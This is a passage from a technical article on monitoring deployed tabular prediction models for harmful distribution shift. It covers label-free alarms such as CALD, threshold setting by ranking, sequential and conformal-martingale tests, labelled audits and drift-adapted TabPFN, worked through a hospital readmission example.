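For the hospital, the test result can serve as the classifier. If $\pi$ is the readmission rate, the share of patients with the result is $0.4\,\pi + 0.1\,(1 - \pi)$. A share of 16% gives a readmission rate of 20%, which implies the accuracy of 80%. The estimate is imprecise because the groups overlap. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is about 1.2 points for the share and 3.9 points for the readmission rate, so the 95% interval for the readmission rate runs from about 12% to 28%.

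Nguyen and colleagues list pure label shift as out of scope, but their test shows that CALD often responds to it. When they changed the class frequencies, CALD's AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven of ten datasets. It stayed near its no-shift value on Bank Marketing and the diabetes data, where the classes have such similar inputs that changing their frequencies hardly alters the overall input distribution. The label shifts barely affected accuracy, so most of the alarms would have been false from a user's point of view.

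If a class is missing from the support set, the model gets every case of that class wrong. Suppose the hospital predicts where patients go after discharge, and a new hospice opens that now takes 8% of them. The model can only choose among the old destinations, so it is wrong about that 8%. An alarm can detect this if hospice patients look different from earlier patients. If they resemble patients who used to go to nursing homes, the inputs may not change at all. Nguyen and colleagues treat a new class as a special case of label shift, but the estimation method above doesn't work here because the hospital has no labelled examples of the new class.

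Adversarial inputs are rows that someone has altered to get a particular prediction, such as a loan application that understates the applicant's debts. In a batch of 128 applicants, one such row contributes less than 1% of CALD's disagreement loss, so it is unlikely to trigger the alarm. If many applicants do this, the inputs may shift visibly, but a careful group could avoid this by copying the values of typical honest applicants. Nguyen and colleagues exclude such cases because their false-alarm guarantee assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, and an adversary can choose rows in response to the alarm.

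Broken pipelines range from easy to impossible to detect. Simple checks can catch a missing column, text in a numeric field or an age of 900 before the model runs, and Nguyen and colleagues leave such errors to these checks. A faulty merge that gives each patient someone else's blood test result is harder to catch. The column keeps the same distribution, so a check on that column alone cannot detect the error. A domain classifier that uses all columns could detect that the results are no longer related to age or diagnosis. But if the blood test was unrelated to all the other columns, the scrambled table has exactly the same distribution as the old one. No alarm without labels can then detect the error, even though the model is relying on other patients' results.

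## Setting thresholds, using a few labels and responding to an alarm

An alarm's threshold determines how often it goes off when nothing has changed. For most of the batch alarms above, the hospital sets the threshold by scoring unshifted batches and checking where the new batch ranks among them.

### Ranking a new batch against old ones

Suppose the hospital has scored $K$ unshifted batches, and the new batch is unshifted too. If all $K+1$ batches are independent draws from the same distribution and the hospital scores them in the same way, their scores are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely. The new batch then has a $1/(K+1)$ chance of taking any particular rank.

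CALD raises an alarm when the new batch's anchor loss is below the third-lowest of 50 old losses. The new loss then ranks first, second or third among 51, so the probability of a false alarm is 3/51, or 5.9%. For a target level $\alpha$, the general bound of Nguyen and colleagues is

$$\Pr(\text{false alarm}) \;\le\; \frac{\lceil \alpha (K+1) \rceil}{K+1} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{1}{K+1},$$

where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up. With $\alpha$ = 5% and $K$ = 50, this is about 7%. Their proof also claims a tighter limit of 5%, but this appears to be a counting error that leaves out the third rank. In their tests on unshifted data from six datasets, the average false-alarm rate was between 6.4% and 6.8%, which fits the 7% bound but not the 5% claim. A hospital that wants exactly 5% can score 59 old batches and keep the third-lowest loss as the threshold, since 3/60 is 5%.

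These probabilities are averages over all the reference records the hospital might have drawn. It has only one, and the third-lowest of its 50 losses can be unusually high or low by chance. For nine out of ten records of 50 batches, the false-alarm rate is between about 2% and 12%. With 500 old batches, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 7%.

Exchangeability also limits how the hospital may choose its settings. In their main tests, Nguyen and colleagues selected CALD's learning rate for each dataset by comparing training runs on unshifted and shifted batches. The bound doesn't cover this procedure, and a hospital couldn't copy it without examples of the shift it wants to detect. Fixing the learning rate at 0.001 for every dataset restores the bound. This lowered the average AUROC by only 0.005, but the changes on individual datasets were much larger. For TabICL on CIFAR-10 the AUROC fell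 from 0.996 to 0.769, while for TabPFN on one version of Camelyon17 it rose from 0.675 to 0.999.

The reference batches must also be collected in the same way as the new ones. If the hospital draws its reference batches at random from a whole year but tests one week at a time, a normal flu season can set off the alarm. Using past weeks as reference batches would avoid this, but 50 of them take almost a year to collect. Fifty separate batches of 128 patients also require 6,400 patients, more than the hospital's 5,000 labelled discharges. These patients need no labels, but reusing them across batches makes the reference losses vary too little around the average of that pool, so false alarms become more common.

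### Computing cost, batch size and the anchor set

CALD takes 50 training steps for every batch. Nguyen and colleagues timed it on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics card, with batches of 128 rows. They also tested how accurate it remains after ten steps, using 15 dataset versions (Camelyon17 appears with two image encoders).

| | TabPFN | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 50 steps | 8.4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
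| Time for 10 steps | 1.7 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Average AUROC after 50 steps | 0.904 | 0.930 |
| Average AUROC after 10 steps | 0.845 | 0.851 |

CALD with TabPFN takes about eight seconds to score a batch, while 15 other alarms that Nguyen and colleagues tested took between 0.0003 and 0.67 seconds. The difference hardly matters for a hospital with one batch a week, and scoring 50 reference batches takes seven minutes. But a card company that checks ten million payments a day in batches of 128 would need about 180 hours of computing per day, so it would have to check a sample.

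Nguyen and colleagues recommend ten steps because the AUROC reached 95% of its final value within ten steps on 14 of the 15 dataset versions with TabPFN and on 12 with TabICL. But it doesn't always stay there. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, TabPFN's AUROC was 0.998 after five steps, 0.821 after ten and 0.999 after fifty. After exactly ten steps, the AUROC was within 5% of its final value on only nine of the 15 versions with TabPFN and eight with TabICL. Unless computing time is scarce, 50 steps seem the safer choice.

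The batch size probably matters more than the size of the anchor set. Nguyen and colleagues expect the random variation of the anchor loss to shrink with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large would halve it. They haven't tested this, since their ablations vary the support and anchor sets but not the batch size. Larger batches also take longer to fill. A hospital with 20 discharges a day needs about six days to fill a batch of 128 and almost four weeks for one of 512.

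The anchor set can be small. The spread of the losses was almost the same with 16 anchor rows as with 256, and on three datasets the AUROC stayed above 0.99 in all but one setting. The support set needs more rows, since the AUROC fell to between 0.76 and 0.91 with 100 support rows and recovered with 250.

Moderate errors in the anchor set seem to do little harm. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced up to 25% of its rows with shifted ones, the AUROC changed by at most 0.03 on the datasets where they completed the test. Those datasets don't include CIFAR-10 or PACS, a set of images in several artistic styles. The effect of wrong labels is harder to judge. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.92 with clean labels, 0.76 with 5% of them wrong and 0.96 with 20% wrong. This variation is probably noise, as Nguyen and colleagues argue, but with only three random seeds per setting, the test could have missed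 a real loss of several points.

### Testing every day

If the hospital were large enough to fill a batch every day, a test at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year, with a 51% chance of at least one in the first two weeks. All these tests use the same reference record, so if that record happens to be unrepresentative, the false-alarm rate can be well above 5% for all of them. A rate of 12% would produce about 44 false alarms a year.

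The simplest way to keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of daily tests below 5% is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which allows each test only 0.014%. A ranking can produce a probability that small only if the new batch ranks lowest among at least 7,300 batches. The hospital would need more than 900,000 past patients to form that many batches.

Sequential tests are better suited to repeated checks, because they control the probability of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the hospital checks. With labels, the hospital can apply such a test directly to the error rate. *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences, which are confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the error rate since deployment exceeds an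 upper bound on the old error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

Bounds that hold at all times are wider than ordinary ones. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple version if week $t$ gets a share of the permitted error probability proportional to $1/t^2$, scaled so that the shares add up to the total. Suppose the hospital labels 20 patients a week and allows a total error probability of 2.5%. After ten weeks, its lower bound is 14.8 percentage points below the observed error rate. The gap would have been 9.6 points if it had planned to look only once, at week ten. More refined methods give tighter bounds.

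*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) extends this to unlabelled data. It uses a second model that estimates the first model's error on each row, and flags the rows where this estimate is high. The share of flagged rows then takes the place of the error rate:

$$\text{alarm at time } t \quad\text{if}\quad \hat L_t > \hat U + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

Here $\hat L_t$ is a lower bound on the average share of flagged rows since deployment, $\hat U$ is an upper bound on the share in the old data, and $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerance. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities, for example 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. But the flags come from a model fitted on old labels, and if they stop matching errors after a shift, the test can miss a real loss of accuracy, as the confidence alarms do.

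Averaging over the whole period also delays alarms about sudden changes. Suppose $\hat U$ is 22%, the tolerance is 5 points, and 20% of patients are flagged during the first 50 weeks and 40% afterwards. Even with unlimited patients per week, the average takes 27 weeks after the change to pass the 27% threshold. The hospital could restart the average from time to time, but each restart begins a new test with its own chance of a false alarm.

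### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Conformal martingales approach the same problem through betting. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes the procedure as a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that the rows are independent draws from one distribution. Each new score gets a p-value from its rank, and if nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after every p-value by a factor that averages 1 under an even spread. One possible factor is

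$$f(p) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}},$$

which is 5 for a p-value of 1%, 1 for 25% and 0.56 for 80%. Without a shift, the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, so at the 5% level the alarm goes off at 20.

If a batch scores below all 50 old ones, its p-value is 1/51 and the capital grows by a factor of 3.6. Three such days in a row raise the capital from 1 to about 45. A single strange day doesn't set off the alarm, so the test avoids the 18 false alarms a year. The hospital can also apply the method patient by patient, using the model's confidence for each patient as the score. For concept shift, *Deceptive Risk Minimization* uses scores that depend on the label, so that version requires outcomes. *WATCH* (2025) generalises the method to weighted p-values, in which some earlier rows count more than others, and also lets the user stop at any time.

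The simple version is slow to detect shifts that begin late. With the factor above, the capital shrinks by about 18% on a typical unshifted day, so after 100 such days it is around four billionths. Reaching 20 would then take 18 days of extreme scores instead of three. One remedy is to keep part of the capital in reserve and use it to start new bets later.

The choice of reference scores is a further difficulty. Standard conformal martingales rank each score among all the scores seen so far, including those from after the shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how these later scores gradually make the new rows look normal. Suppose there are 50 old batches and every shifted batch scores below all of them. The first shifted batch has a p-value of 2%, but after 50 shifted batches, the p-values of further ones average about 25%, and the martingale's capital grows far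 more slowly.

A fixed reference set avoids this but brings back the risk that the recorded losses are unrepresentative by chance. If the 50 old losses happen to be too high, unshifted batches will keep getting p-values that are too low, and the betting test will eventually raise a false alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* describes a method, proposed in 2026, that addresses this by combining a fixed reference set with a penalty that covers the error in the reference distribution.

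All these martingales test whether the scores have changed. With a score that doesn't use labels, they fix the problem of repeated testing, but harmless changes can still trigger an alarm.

### How many labels an audit needs

A hospital that can obtain some outcomes can check for degradation more directly by picking new patients at random, finding out what happened to them and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its earlier accuracy. This also detects concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, which no alarm can detect without labels.

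The number of labels depends on the size of the loss. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real loss), the usual approximation is

$$n = \left( \frac{1.645\sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)}}{a_0 - a_1} \right)^2,$$

where $a_0$ is the old accuracy, which the formula treats as known exactly, and $a_1$ is the new accuracy. The table assumes an old accuracy of 90%.

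| New accuracy | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 72% | about 25 |
| 80% | about 70 |
| 85% | about 250 |
| 87% | about 670 |

The first row is the 18-point loss from the section on confidence, where average confidence fell by only 4 points. Twenty-five labels would usually have been enough to detect it. Detecting a loss about a third as large takes about ten times as many labels. With 70 labels, the practical rule is to raise an alarm if the model is wrong for 12 or more patients. Calculated from exact binomial probabilities, this rule has a false-alarm rate of 4.4% and a 77% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy to 80%.

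A fixed audit of 70 patients every month uses 840 labels a year and happens whether or not there is an alarm. Auditing 70 patients only after an alarm would use more labels if the alarms came from daily tests at the 5% level, because false alarms alone would require about 1,260 a year. Audits after alarms make more sense with a sequential test, which gives few false alarms, and in addition to a fixed audit rather than instead of it. Monthly audits are also repeated tests, with a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year at the 5% level, so a confidence sequence is useful here too.

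The hospital can use the same labels to estimate the overconfidence gap. Suppose the model's average confidence for the 70 audited patients is 88% and it is right for 56 of them, or 80%. The estimated gap is 8 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 17 points. The hospital needs about 250 labels to measure the gap to within 5 points.

The hospital can also use the estimated gap to estimate accuracy across all new patients, including those it didn't audit. It subtracts the gap from their average confidence, using the identity from the section on confidence. This estimate is slightly more precise than the accuracy on the audited patients alone, because confidence explains some of the variation in which predictions are correct. If half the patients have a confidence of 95% and half 65%, and these figures are right, the hospital needs about 14% fewer labels for the same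 precision.

### Tracking coverage as labels arrive late

An audit can't speed up an outcome that takes six months, and the first outcomes to arrive are a biased sample. If a patient returns after two weeks, the hospital knows the outcome then, but it has to wait the full six months to know that a patient has not returned. One month after discharge, every known outcome is therefore a readmission. A model that correctly gives most patients a low risk would score badly on these cases. The hospital should group patients by discharge date and evaluate a group only when all its outcomes are due. It could also monitor an outcome that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days, though a shift may affect the two outcomes differently.

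Length of stay is known at discharge, so interval coverage can give an earlier warning. For 200 patients and 90% intervals, a one-sided alarm at the 5% level goes off if fewer than 173 true values fall inside. If 52 values fall outside and 45 of those are above the interval, patients are staying longer than the model predicts. An even split would mean that the intervals are too narrow. Here too the hospital should group patients by admission date, because short stays end first.

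For readmission, the hospital can track conformal prediction sets in the same way. Their guarantee comes from the same ranking argument as CALD's. With 1,000 held-back patients and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 901st-lowest score, and a new patient's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 scores. Coverage is convenient to monitor because the hospital chooses its normal level, regardless of the model's accuracy.

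But overall coverage can hide a deterioration, since with two classes a set that contains both labels is always right.

| | Sets with one label | Share of these that are right | Sets with both labels | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 160 | 87.5% | 40 | 90% |
| After | 100 | 80% | 100 | 90% |

The hospital should therefore track coverage separately by set size, as De Melo Costa and colleagues did in their benchmark. The average set size, here 1.2 before and 1.5 after, is available immediately because it needs no labels. But like average confidence, it can stay the same while accuracy falls.

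### Withholding predictions and refreshing the support set

The quickest response to an alarm is to stop using the predictions and let doctors decide. Doing this for a whole batch gives doctors a lot of extra work, and a batch alarm doesn't show which patients are affected. If the inputs have changed, the hospital can use a domain classifier to find the patients least like the earlier ones, withhold their predictions and keep using the model for the rest. If only the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the classifier can't detect the change, and the hospital has to compare errors across groups of audited patients.

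A PFN is unusually easy to update, because the hospital can do it by changing the rows in the support set. Under covariate shift, the old rows are still correct, so the hospital should keep them and add labelled examples of the new kinds of patients. Under label shift, it can instead rescale the predicted probabilities, using either estimates of the new class frequencies or DistPFN, though DistPFN can overcorrect.

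Concept shift is harder to correct. In the earlier example, a home-visit programme cut the readmission rate of frail patients from 60% to 20%. The old support set contains 1,000 frail patients, 600 of whom were readmitted. If the hospital adds 300 recent discharges, 60 of them frail and 12 of those readmitted, the rate among all frail patients in the support set is still 58%. A model that assumes all rows come from the same process will hardly change its predictions. If the hospital uses only the 300 recent rows, the rate is right on average, but with 60 frail patients its standard error is 5 points. The model also loses the old rows' information about other patients. Adding a column with the discharge date is a compromise, if the model learns to use it.

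A new support set also invalidates the old reference record, because CALD's bound requires the same support set throughout. Rescoring 50 batches takes minutes, but after a real shift the batches must come from the new patients, and collecting 6,400 of these patients at 20 discharges a day takes almost 11 months. Until then, labelled audits are the more dependable check.

### Adapting the model to drift

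*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* builds the adaptation into pretraining by replacing the single data-generating process of an ordinary PFN with one that changes over time. Its generator draws a structural causal model, as for the original TabPFN, and selects a few of the relationships in it. A second, smaller causal model takes the time period as input and outputs how much the strength of each selected relationship changes in that period. The generator then produces rows for a series of periods and includes the period as an extra input in each row. The network learns to use labelled rows from earlier periods to predict the labels of rows in later ones.

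This allows the model to continue a trend. Suppose the readmission rate of frail patients was 60%, 55%, 50% and 45% in the last four years. An ordinary PFN without dates would predict something near the average of 52.5% for next year, while a drift-resilient one can learn to predict about 40%. The changes can affect the inputs, the class frequencies or the relation between inputs and classes, so the approach also covers concept shift if the old labels already show the trend. It could not predict the effect of a sudden change, such as the closure of a neighbouring ward, because the labelled rows would contain no sign of it.

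In its developers' 2024 tests, the model had an accuracy of 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest baselines, and an AUROC of 0.832, compared with 0.786. The baselines included boosted trees, the original TabPFN and several methods designed for changes over time. Training and prediction together took 10.9 seconds on average. All 18 datasets involved change over time, the kind of shift the model was built for, and eight were synthetic.

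Nguyen and colleagues tested it on the datasets they had used for CALD and found that it did not close the accuracy gap. Its accuracy on shifted data was 1.4 points lower than standard TabPFN's on average across the 15 dataset versions, and 2.2 points lower on the eight harmful shifts, all of which remained harmful. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Standard: unshifted | Standard: shifted | Drift-resilient: unshifted | Drift-resilient: shifted |
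|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 90.4% | 6.9% | 77.7% | 10.6% |
| PACS | 99.8% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 67.0% | 74.1% | 59.2% |
| Waterbirds | 98.8% | 87.1% | 98.7% | 82.3% |
| CelebA (photos of faces) | 95.2% | 90.8% | 94.6% | 87.3% |
| Bank Marketing | 90.2% | 85.9% | 90.1% | 85.9% |

On Covertype, the standard model lost 83.5 points of accuracy under shift and the drift-resilient model lost 67.1, but the loss was smaller mostly because the drift-resilient model did worse on unshifted data. On CelebA, the standard model lost 4.5 points and the drift-resilient model lost 7.3, so a shift that was benign for the standard model would count as harmful for the drift-resilient one.

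This is a fair test of whether the model helps against arbitrary shifts, but it gives little evidence about gradual change. Most of the datasets have no time dimension. In PACS, the labelled rows are photos and the new ones are paintings, cartoons and sketches, so there is no trend to continue. Bank Marketing does split by date, with calls from May to August 2008 as old data and calls from October and November as new data, but the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in between, in September. Part of Drift-Resilient TabPFN's lower accuracy may also reflect an older model, since it builds on the first generation of TabPFN and the standard model was version 2.5.

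Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a detector should run before any adapted model, since a user can't know in advance whether the next shift will be the kind the model was pretrained for. That seems right for sudden changes. When records are dated and change is slow, the adapted model can still be the better choice. In the Brazilian kidney registry, it was better by F1, though not by calibration. A hospital with several years of labelled discharges can find out which model works better on its data by giving both models the records up to a past year and comparing their accuracy and calibration on the following year.
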